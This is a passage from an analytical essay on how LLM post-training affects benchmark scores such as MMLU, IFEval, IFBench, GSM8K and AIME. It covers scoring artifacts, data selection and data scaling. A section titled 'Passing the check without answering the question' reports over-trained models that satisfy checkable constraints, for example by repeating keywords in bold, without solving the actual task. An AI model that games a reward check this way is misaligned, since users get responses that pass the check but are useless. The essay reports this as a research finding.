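| Code replaced by Nemotron data | 48.6 | 26.6 | 74.4 | 33.0 |
| Code replaced by Python algorithms | 48.0 | 29.4 | 72.1 | 33.0 |

MMLU and IFEval scores have a correlation of 0.91 across these eight mixes. Replacing one set of coding problems with another lowers MMLU by about 4 points, though neither set teaches much history or law. The persona instructions don't change the MATH score, so a general improvement in reasoning probably didn't cause the MMLU gain.

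The scoring method seems a more likely cause. The scoring program discards the model's reasoning trace, then searches the rest of the response for an answer letter. A model that reaches the right answer in its reasoning but doesn't state it clearly afterward gets no credit. By the formula above, if knowledge stayed the same, the program failed to find an answer in at least 18 percent of the base-mix model's responses.

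GPQA, the set of very hard science questions, doesn't fit this explanation well. It is also multiple-choice, and the evaluator extracts its answers the same way. If the base-mix model had lost 18 percent of its GPQA answers too, the persona instructions should have raised that score from 31.0 to about 38, but it reached only 31.3. The base mix came from a collection of math, coding and science problems, so perhaps the model already answered science questions in the expected form and had trouble mainly with MMLU's other subjects. MMLU scores for each subject would help test this.

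### Training on the test task

Models can also learn to handle multiple-choice questions before post-training begins. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test's form to choose training data, without training on the test questions. For example, developers may add instruction data to pretraining, or choose a pretraining mixture by how well trial models score on benchmarks.

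Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evaluated 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then. To compare models of different sizes, they estimated pretraining compute C as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

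The constant c marks the amount of compute at which scores begin to rise above chance. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after the cutoff and 0 for the others, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then trained every model on the same practice data before testing it again. For MMLU, each model made three passes through about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, around 30 million tokens in all. The newer models' advantage fell from 7.3 points to 0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained far more from this training than newer ones, and some that had scored at chance level rose by more than ten points.

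The practice questions probably did not teach the older models facts they lacked. In another experiment, which changed only the scoring and involved no additional training, the newer models' lead on MMLU was only 0.8 points. The experiment used "cloze" scoring, in which the model receives the question without the options, and the option whose text it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

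Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also did the reverse with ARC (grade-school questions) and HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning), which evaluators normally score by cloze. Under cloze scoring, the newer models led by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the options in the prompt, as in MMLU, the leads on the same questions grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Leaked MMLU questions could not have produced this pattern. The newer models were mostly better at choosing among lettered options.

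This helps explain the flat MMLU score in Tülu 3. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues name Llama 3 among the models whose developers used benchmark results to choose pretraining data, so the Llama models probably handled multiple choice well before Lambert and colleagues started post-training. An older base model might have gained several points from the same post-training without learning any more facts. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models, for one pass over the training data, MMLU rose by 8.6 points.

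### Separating reasoning from recall

Preference tuning raised the 70B Tülu 3 model's MMLU score from 78.9 to 83.3 while its PopQA score fell. The two tests cover different facts, and a model may recognize an answer in a list that it could not produce unaided, so these scores are not enough to conclude that reasoning improved and recall got slightly worse. Preference tuning might instead have made textbook facts easier to recognize while making obscure names harder to recall.

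Scores without a chain of thought are more informative. In the comparison of mixtures, the 70B model scored 79.4 after supervised fine-tuning, presumably in the same setting as the 8B model. After all post-training stages, it scored 79.2 without a chain of thought and 83.2 with one. Nearly all of the gain therefore depends on letting the model write out its reasoning. If post-training had made more textbook facts available to the model, the score without a chain of thought should have risen too.

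The result is less clear at 8B. Preference tuning raised the MMLU score by 2.3 points even without a chain of thought, and PopQA did not change. This might be because the model got better at handling the answer options. TruthfulQA, another multiple-choice test that needs no written answer, rose by 9.3 points in the same stage.

MMLU-Pro is a harder test that puts more weight on reasoning. It has over 12,000 questions, according to *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), and each has ten options, so random guessing scores about 10 percent. The developers of MMLU-Pro found that using a chain of thought greatly improved scores on it but not on the original MMLU. The prompt comparison in Tülu 3 is roughly consistent with the finding about MMLU. For models of about 8 billion parameters, the best chain-of-thought prompt changed the MMLU score by between −0.3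 and +4.4 points.

The post-training recipe noticeably affects MMLU-Pro scores. Lambert and colleagues compared three models built on Llama 3.1 70B. Hermes 3 scored 60.3, Tülu 3 scored 65.8 and Meta's own version scored 68.3. Their scores span 8.0 points, compared with 4.9 on MMLU, where the models rank in the same order. Since all three share the same pretraining, the gaps are more likely to come from differences in how the models reason and answer than from differences in the facts they learned.

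GPQA gives weaker support. Preference tuning raised the 70B Tülu model's score from 43.3 to 48.0, but the 8B model's score fell from 31.9 to 31.2. In Olmo 3, the 7B Think model scored 45.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 46.2 at the end of post-training, while its score on the 2025 AIME rose by 7.0 points. GPQA scores also vary too much between runs to show small gains. Better mathematical reasoning evidently doesn't always help with expert science questions, which may require facts that the model lacks.

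In a larger statistical study, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) conclude that the total MMLU score mainly reflects the retrieval of facts. Their results support the view that MMLU depends more on recall than on reasoning, but less strongly than they claim. They analyzed the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 test questions, estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, and then examined which features of a question's wording predicted its difficulty.

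The simplest support for this is the mix of subjects, since nearly 78 percent of the questions are outside science, technology, engineering and math (STEM). The division is imperfect, because college biology requires a lot of recall and formal logic counts as non-STEM. The wording of the questions explains only about 3.6 percent of the variation in difficulty, so it is weak evidence of what a question requires. Paquin and Jain also found a correlation of 0.965 between models' ability on STEM questions and their ability on the rest, so models that do well on one part nearly always do well on the other. But this correlation compares different models, and post-training can still improve one model's reasoning without improving its recall.

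The mix of subjects reduces the effect of such an improvement on the overall score. If post-training raised accuracy by 5 points on STEM questions and left the rest unchanged, the score over all questions would rise by 1.1 points. Lambert and colleagues weight the 57 subjects equally, so STEM makes up a third of their average and the rise would be 1.7 points.

### Faulty questions and the ceiling

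Some MMLU questions have no defensible answer, or have the wrong one in the answer key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, a set called MMLU-Redux. The paper estimates that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions are faulty. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. The answer key for a logic question accepts only one of two equivalent formulas.

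Gema and colleagues found faults in 57 percent of the virology questions they checked, the highest share of any subject. Counting only the sound questions raised Llama 3.1 405B's virology score from 57 to 93 percent and its rank from 16th to first. In professional law and formal logic, however, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorized the answer key, which would raise their scores without improving their knowledge of the subject.

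Leading models are now close to this ceiling. Precision AI Academy, a training company whose figures are only a rough guide, puts the best models at 88 to 94 percent on MMLU in May 2026. MMLU-Pro is also nearly saturated. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* leaderboard with 92.38 percent as of September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have leveled off.

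The ceiling matters much less for the models in these comparisons. Olmo 3 Think 32B's MMLU errors fell by 7 percent between supervised fine-tuning and version 3.1. If every faulty question counted as an unavoidable error, the model would have had only 8.2 points left to gain instead of 14.7, and its avoidable errors would have fallen by 13 percent. That is still far less than the 61 percent drop in its IFEval errors. The 8B Tülu models score in the 60s, where the ceiling has very little effect.

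### How much of the flatness comes from the test

Guessing and faulty questions make real gains look smaller. In the comparison of Tülu mixtures at 8B, correcting for guessing raises the gain from 0.3 to 0.4 points, and also correcting for faulty questions barely changes it. Neither correction makes the gain distinguishable from chance.

Scoring without a chain of thought could hide a larger gain. The newer model scored 65.9 with a chain of thought. If the older model would have scored at least 61.8 the same way, the hidden gain is at most about 4 points, or 11 percent of the older model's errors, compared with 53 percent on IFEval. At 70B, a chain of thought did not raise the newer model's score after supervised fine-tuning, so there is no sign of a hidden gain there.

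Learning the answer format can make knowledge seem to grow when it hasn't, as it probably did in the Olmo 3 experiments with persona instructions. Chain-of-thought scoring can also make better reasoning look like more knowledge. The test therefore accounts for at most a small part of the difference between MMLU and IFEval in Tülu 3, and even the 4 points it might hide at 8B would mostly reflect reasoning.

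## Where the gains in instruction following come from

IFEval tests a small set of skills repeatedly. Its 541 prompts cover many topics but use only 25 types of checkable instruction, so each type appears in more than 20 prompts on average. A model that learns to avoid commas can do so in an essay about ice rinks or a letter to a landlord. MMLU and PopQA lack this repetition, so learning where Zijah Sokolović was born answers only one of PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions.

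Six of the 25 instruction types in Zhou and colleagues' list concern visible format, such as bullet points or a title. Four set the length of the response or its parts, and four concern keywords and letters. The other eleven cover things like capital letters, commas, the response's language and its closing phrase.

All-or-nothing scoring can make gains look larger, because a prompt can contain up to three constraints and the model must satisfy all of them to pass. If a model satisfies each constraint 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it passes 51 percent of three-constraint prompts (0.8³). At 95 percent, it passes 86 percent. A 15-point improvement on individual constraints therefore raises the pass rate on those prompts by 35 points.

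### From a prompt to a reward

One IFEval prompt asks for a funny name for a time zone that is 5 minutes and 28 seconds ahead of UTC. It also tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering, with nothing in front of it. In a sample response from Zhou and colleagues, the model copies the request and then suggests "Timey-Wimey 5:28". A program can verify the repetition just by comparing the start of the response with the request. A response that opened with "Sure!" would fail the strict check regardless of how funny the name was.

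In the last stage of Tülu 3's training, similar programs supply the reward. Lambert and colleagues took prompts from the older Tülu 2 mixture, added constraints from IFEval's list, and wrote a checking function for each type. For a prompt x and the model's response y, training maximizes the average value of

v(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here v is 10 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. As in preference tuning, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model, and the KL term, weighted by β, penalizes the model for moving away from that copy. On a training prompt that asks for the same kind of repetition, an attempt that starts by copying the request gets 10, and one that starts with "Sure!" gets 0. The algorithm then makes the choices in the successful attempt more probable. With enough varied prompts, the model can learn to copy the request first on any topic.

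### Training data that match the test

The Tülu 3 models had trained on IFEval's constraints well before this stage. For supervised fine-tuning, Lambert and colleagues wrote one or two sample instructions for each of the 25 constraint types, 33 in all. They gave GPT-4o one sample at a time, along with an invented persona, and asked for a new instruction of the same kind. GPT-4o also wrote the responses. This produced the 29,980 instruction-following prompts in the persona data, or about 1,200 per type if the types are evenly represented.

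To make preference pairs from some of these prompts, they had GPT-4o loosen one constraint in each prompt and used a response to the loosened version as the rejected response to the original. Both responses in such a pair can be fluent and relevant, so the main thing the model can learn from the pair is to follow the constraint.

A second set of preference data combined 65,530 older prompts with IFEval constraints and used GPT-4o's ratings to pick the better response. These ratings poorly predicted whether a response satisfied its constraints. When Lambert and colleagues ran checking programs on a similar set of more than 66,000 pairs, only about 26,000 of the preferred responses passed. Training on only those pairs raised the IFEval score by just 1 point, perhaps because many of the rejected responses satisfied the constraints too.

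Reinforcement learning does not require good example responses, which are scarce when a prompt has several constraints. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) collected responses from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. The best model, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, satisfied every constraint in 26 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 21 percent. They then trained the preference-tuned Tülu 3 8B model in two ways on the same prompts. It scored 79.7 on IFEval after further preference tuning and 89.7 after reinforcement learning.

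Results on data selection also suggest that the model needs practice on many kinds of constraint. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods for choosing a small, high-quality subset of a fine-tuning dataset. The subsets improved scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave the best IFEval scores. This conflicts with the corollary of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a small set of good examples is enough.

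### Constraints that IFEval lacks

The training data copy IFEval's list of constraints, so a high score could mean that a model has learned 25 rules rather than a general ability to follow instructions. Lambert and colleagues kept a test with 52 other types of constraint, IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution"), out of development, which helps to show whether the ability is general.

| Model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
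|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.1 | 23.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 82.4 | 24.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B, SFT | 82.1 | 26.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 83.2 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.0 | 34.5 |

Every model scores more than 50 points lower on IFEval-OOD than on IFEval. Lambert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but the gap alone is weak evidence because many of the new constraints are harder, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The experiment with the persona data is more convincing, since those data raised IFEval scores by 19 points but did not improve IFEval-OOD scores. Preference tuning did carry over somewhat for the 8B model, raising its IFEval-OOD score by 6.3 points.

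Pyatkin and colleagues expanded this work into IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint, several of which also appear in IFEval-OOD. One constraint requires a response to contain two statements for every question. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench.

They also wrote 29 new types of constraint for training. They combined these with IFEval's 25, put several in each prompt, and trained the preference-tuned Tülu 3 8B model with reinforcement learning:

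| Test and category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all prompts | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFEval, format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| IFEval, letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| IFEval, keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFEval, length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench, all prompts | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench, format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, word choice | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

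Training removed 59 percent of the errors on IFEval and 26 percent of those on IFBench, so the skill carries over in part.

However, some of IFBench's constraints resemble ones the model was trained on. One, which requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, appears in the training list in almost the same words. Others are variations, such as a constraint that requires ten palindromes where the training list has one that requires a single palindrome. These overlaps probably account for some of the improvement. They are less common among the format constraints, such as an emoji after every sentence or brackets nested five deep, but the format score still rose by 29 points.

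Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt, rather than fewer, improved scores on both IFEval and IFBench, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Adding more of IFEval's own constraint types to the training list raised IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench scores.

Another experiment kept the constraint types the same and changed the numbers in them. For example, the limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training but between 1 and 20 in the test. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. If they had learned to count sentences in general, the range should hardly have mattered. Training on a wider range that included the test's range worked as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

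Rewording a prompt seems to matter less. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) introduces IFEval++, which groups each prompt with reworded and altered versions and gives credit only if the model succeeds on all ten. The score of the top model on IFEval fell from 92.1 to 71.0, and that of the weakest fell from 58.0 to 22.2. Much of this drop comes from requiring ten successes, since a model that passed each version 92.1 percent of the time, independently, would pass all ten only 44 percent of the time. When the test required success on only two rephrased versions, the top model still scored 89.6.

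More recent projects reward models for meeting constraints that a simple program can't check. According to *LIFT* (2026), the 2026 benchmarks AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints use expert-written rubrics with up to 40 criteria per prompt. Training with rewards based on such rubrics also improved scores on instruction-following tests that the training did not target.

### Passing the check without answering the question

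A model can satisfy a constraint and still give a useless response. Pyatkin and colleagues show a prompt that asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. Their over-trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

The training that raised the Tülu model's IFEval score to 92.2 also lowered its scores on two other benchmarks. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 percent, and its MMLU score fell from 68.7 to 66.4.

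Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a second reward for the response's overall quality. A response that passed the check gained a point if a separate scoring model rated it highly and lost half a point if not. The win rate recovered to 31.6 percent, but the model reached only 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. Some of the improvement on IFBench may therefore have come from putting the constraint ahead of the task, although this run may also have been shorter than the others.

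The split is even sharper in a Qwen 2.5 7B base model trained directly with reinforcement learning on constraints. It scored 87.8 on IFEval, higher than the final Tülu 3 70B model, but won only 1.1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and solved 15.3 percent of GSM8K problems. Satisfying checkable constraints, which is all IFEval measures, is evidently a separate skill from giving helpful answers.

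### What base models can already do

Research from 2023 and 2024 suggests that base models already have most of what they need to give helpful answers. Given only a question, a base model may repeat it, invent more questions or ramble. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got much better responses without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a prompt of about 1,000 tokens before the user's question, containing a description of a helpful assistant and three sample questions with answers.

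GPT models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for Meta's post-trained version. The Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's fine-tuned version. Using a different set of three examples in the prompt gave almost the same result. Zhao and colleagues replied in 2024 that this kind of prompting is weaker than fine-tuning, and Lin and colleagues themselves thought that coding and math might still need fine-tuning.

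Lin and colleagues also compared base and post-trained models one token at a time. They gave the base model the post-trained model's response so far and checked which next token it ranked first. The two models agreed on 77.7 percent of tokens, and the differences were mostly in stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank". This comparison favors the base model because it gets a well-written opening to continue. A few differences can also matter a great deal, as Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* with the example of a weak chess engine that might choose the same move as a strong one 95 percent of the time.

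Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the roughly 1,000 responses from the LIMA dataset, leaving the prompts blank. In comparisons judged by a language model, the resulting model won 43.3 percent of the time against the same base model fine-tuned on both prompts and responses, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The base model without fine-tuning won 2.4 percent of the time against that same opponent.

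The base model could apparently already match responses to instructions before fine-tuning. It gave the correct response to an instruction a higher probability than a random response from the same dataset 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent after ordinary instruction tuning.

Fine-tuning on narrow data also improved instruction following in some cases. Training only on grade-school math problems gave a win rate of 23.7 percent, and training only on poems gave 22.9 percent, but training only on chess games gave 2.1 percent. Hewitt and colleagues reached 24.4 percent without any fine-tuning by adjusting the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules make the response more likely to end as it gets longer, make repeated words less likely, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 tokens.

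Instruction data hidden in Llama 2's pretraining could explain these results. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with blank prompts on an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and the win rate was 43.7 percent.

### Which part of the gain is new

Post-training seems to bring out a model's existing ability to answer in a helpful form. A short prompt, training on a thousand responses without their questions, or three rules can bring out much of this ability, and none of these could teach the model much about the subjects of the questions. Win rates against models with ordinary fine-tuning stay below 50 percent, so ordinary fine-tuning does add something.

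Simple format constraints probably belong here too. The Tülu model already passed 94.2 percent of them before the extra reinforcement learning. When Pyatkin and colleagues left either format or letter-case constraints out of that training, the IFEval score barely changed. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered it the most. Those constraints often require a model to keep count as it writes, and training on other constraints did not make up for leaving them out.

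Counting and satisfying several constraints at once are therefore the skills most likely to be learned during post-training. The large models that satisfied all the constraints in only 15 to 26 percent of cases had already been through post-training, so knowing how to answer helpfully was not enough. The rise from 7.0 to 48.1 on IFBench's word-choice constraints is also hard to explain as a change of style.

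Even so, the base models must have had some of this ability. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model directly with reinforcement learning, it reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench without seeing any example responses. It must have satisfied some constraints on its own, or there would have been nothing to reward. Its IFBench score was almost 10 points higher than the Tülu model's, probably because it learned to reason in writing before answering, which lets a model plan and count. Pyatkin and colleagues did not measure how often the untrained base model solves the hardest prompts over many attempts. Measuring this would help show whether training created the ability to solve them or made rare successes common.

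About 19 points of Tülu 3's 30.5-point rise on IFEval disappear without the persona data, which train the model on the same constraints that IFEval tests. The other 11 or so are more likely to come from better general habits of answering.

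## What more worked examples teach in math and coding

Many math and coding problems require the same skills, much as IFEval's instructions do. A model that has learned to break a word problem into small calculations can use that skill on the next problem, whether it is about cookies or train tickets. The training data are worked examples, which pair a problem with a written-out solution. They matter, since Tülu 3 scored 12 points lower on GSM8K when trained without its math data. But if the examples teach only the form of a solution, a small set should be enough, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

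### How scores grow with the number of examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this prediction by fine-tuning base models on increasing amounts of data for one task at a time. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the main experiment and up to 70 billion in another. The training sets grew in steps from 100 examples to 10,000, or to all the available data if there was less. For math, they used the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. The other tasks were coding, instruction following and "multi-hop" questions, which require one fact to find another, such as "What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold?" They trained each model for three passes through its data.

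Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

The constants a and b differ for each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on math, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. With 1,000 examples, D^(1/b) is 2.46, so the formula gives 48.0 percent. A model that Raghavendra and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples scored 46.5. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b), or 1.35 in this case. The next table applies the formula to all the tasks for Llama 3 8B:

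| Task and training data | b | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 examples | Rise from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 35% |
| Multi-hop questions (SubQA) | 7.77 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 34% |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 11.90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 21% |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 21.12 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 12% |
| Coding (StarCoder) | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 10% |

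Both instruction-following rows use IFEval. The Conifer prompts contain constraints like those in IFEval, while the Dolly prompts are ordinary questions such as how to start running. The closer match makes scores rise faster, which agrees with the results for the persona data in Tülu 3. Coding improves slowly, gaining only about 7 points as the data grows from 100 to 10,000 examples.

A power law in accuracy eventually has to fail, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor, so the gain in points gets larger every time. The math formula gives 64.8 percent at 10,000 examples and passes 100 percent near 278,000. The real curve must bend below the formula long before that. A power law for the error rate would avoid this, since the error rate can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

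The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the math fit rests on only a few dataset sizes, and a logarithmic curve through its endpoints would stay within 2 points of it. The math score was still climbing at 7,500 examples, which is what matters for the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues saw a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of comparable problems, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the climb.

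### Format levels off before reasoning does

To find out what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers from the Llama 3 8B base model and from versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. They then used GPT-4o to check each one for formatting, calculation and reasoning errors, and a single answer could contain all three.

The required format was a series of smaller questions with answers, then a marker and the final number. In one training problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The first question in the solution is how many she sold in May (24), and the second is how many she sold altogether (72).

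Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then leveled off, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the training set grew. This suggests that the hypothesis is right that format takes very few examples to learn, but wrong that format is the main thing post-training teaches.

The count of reasoning errors is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model assigned the labels, and when it was asked to find reasoning errors, it was told that the response was incorrect. If a response has the right format and correct arithmetic but the wrong answer, a reasoning error is almost the only label left. The number of reasoning errors would therefore follow the total number of mistakes nearly automatically. Raghavendra and colleagues cite the close correlation between the two (r² = 0.98) as support for their view, but the correlation for format errors was also high, at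 0.93. The early leveling off of format errors is better evidence, because the labeling method would not produce it.

They also compared two Llama 3 8B models, one fine-tuned on the 1,000 general examples from LIMA and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which model's responses were better, using the prompt from the LIMA experiments.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
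|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On math, the judge nearly always preferred the model that got far fewer problems right, presumably because that model wrote chatty explanations while the other had learned to write terse questions and answers. The evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis came from the same kind of preference vote, which could easily have failed to reveal a threefold difference in math accuracy.

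The scaling curve is the evidence that 1,000 examples are too few for math. The comparison doesn't show this, because the LIMA data were not math data. The models' prompts also included no sample problems, so the base model scored low partly because it had no example of the kind of response to give.

These results also don't show that the models learned any mathematical facts. GSM8K requires little beyond arithmetic, and apart from an experiment with recent news events, Raghavendra and colleagues did not test knowledge separately from skill. A model could get the same score by learning a new theorem or by getting better at applying one it already knew. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found that math skill is at least partly separable from general knowledge. They multiplied math-specific parameters by a small constant, which raised GSM8K scores by 4 to 17 percent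 without harming MMLU scores.

### From thousands of examples to millions

Datasets soon grew much larger because language models could write the solutions. In *MathScale*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 generate two million math problems with answers. Since 2025, developers have mostly used reasoning models, whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens. Training a model on the output of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation, and the model that writes the solutions is called the teacher.

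Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, built seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million math and coding solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each dataset until its accuracy leveled off, and larger datasets gave better scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench. The last enlargement, which added more solutions to roughly the same problems, still raised the AIME 2025 score from 41.3 to 49.3.

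New problems seemed to help more than extra solutions to the same problems. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on the logarithms of the number of problems and the number of solutions per problem. With both quantities on a common scale, the number of problems had nearly twice the weight (4.8 against 2.6). But they fitted three constants to only seven data points, so the ratio is uncertain.

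The OpenThoughts3 project reached a similar scale with a more general starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose the problems and solutions. The final dataset has 850,000 math, 250,000 coding and 100,000 science examples, with solutions generated by the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

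| Test | Before | After 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 70.8 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The starting model had already been post-trained, so these gains come on top of whatever ordinary fine-tuning had taught it. The GPQA gain may be partly due to format, because the starting score is what random guessing would give on four options. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from subject experts, and the score on its 512 multiple-choice questions didn't improve. That fits the pattern of knowledge scores rising less, although small models do poorly on such a hard exam for many reasons.

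In software engineering, a worked example is a step-by-step record, called a trajectory, of an agent doing a task. An agent is a model that can run commands and edit files over many steps. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected trajectories from two stronger models as they repaired bugs in real software, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the successful ones. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from 12 Python projects, in which a repair counts only if the software passes all the relevant unit tests.

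The share of issues resolved rose from 6.2 percent with no training to 57.8 percent with about 60,000 trajectories, and the curve flattened after 48,000. The 60,000 may include many repeats, because Song and colleagues list 12,567 trajectories after filtering and trained for five passes, which comes to about 63,000. They also list the same 6.2 percent for the untrained model in a different agent framework from the one they used for training and testing, so part of the rise may come from the change of framework. Neither problem is likely to explain most of a fifty-point gain.

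### Whether to repeat examples or add new ones

If the 60,000 trajectories do include repeats, we can't tell from dataset size alone whether a model improved by seeing new examples or by seeing the same ones again. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* by fixing the number of training updates at 51,200. A model could use them for one pass (or epoch) through 51,200 examples, or for many passes through fewer. The data came from the fine-tuning mixture for Olmo 3, and the next table shows the results for the 7B Olmo 3 base model.

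| Passes | Different examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.7 | 22.3 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 33.3 | 29.2 | 20.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 42.3 | 39.2 | 34.0 |

Sixteen passes through 3,200 examples gave far better scores than one pass through 51,200. Two Qwen3 base models showed the same pattern. In each case, scores stopped improving around the time the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions, which is usually a sign of overfitting.

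The GPQA column suggests an explanation. A score of 11.5 is well below the 25 percent that random guessing would give, so the model must often have failed to answer. Kopiczko and colleagues cut responses off at 30,000 tokens. In a separate count on GPQA, the model finished 31 percent of its responses within that limit after one training pass and 99 percent after 16. Accuracy among the finished responses was 43 percent after one pass and 41 percent after 16.

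Most of the GPQA gain therefore came from learning to finish answers. Repetition may also have improved reasoning, since the model that saw the data only once finished few questions, probably the easier ones, and the model trained with repetition was about as accurate on nearly the whole test. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the base model already had, and learning to stop and state an answer would be a clear example.

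Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned models on about 1,000, 102,000 or 889,000 math solutions from DeepSeek-R1, training on each dataset until the model stopped improving on held-out solutions. The scores are averages over 2,157 problems, about 60 percent of them from GSM8K.

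| Different solutions | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.1 | 24.2 |
| 102,000 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
| 889,000 | 77.3 | 67.7 |

Training on more solutions raised the final score of both models, but Llama benefited far more. It gained 43.5 points between the smallest and largest datasets, while Qwen gained only 3.2 from about 300 times as much computation. Even after reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on 1,000 solutions finished at 25.0, compared with 70.4 for the one trained on 889,000.

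The two results mostly don't conflict, because Kopiczko and colleagues asked how best to spend a fixed amount of training, while Ding and colleagues asked how much each dataset could improve a model if training continued for as long as it helped. One pass through 51,200 long solutions was too little training for the model to learn to finish its answers. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't run a second pass on that dataset because it would have exceeded their limit on updates.

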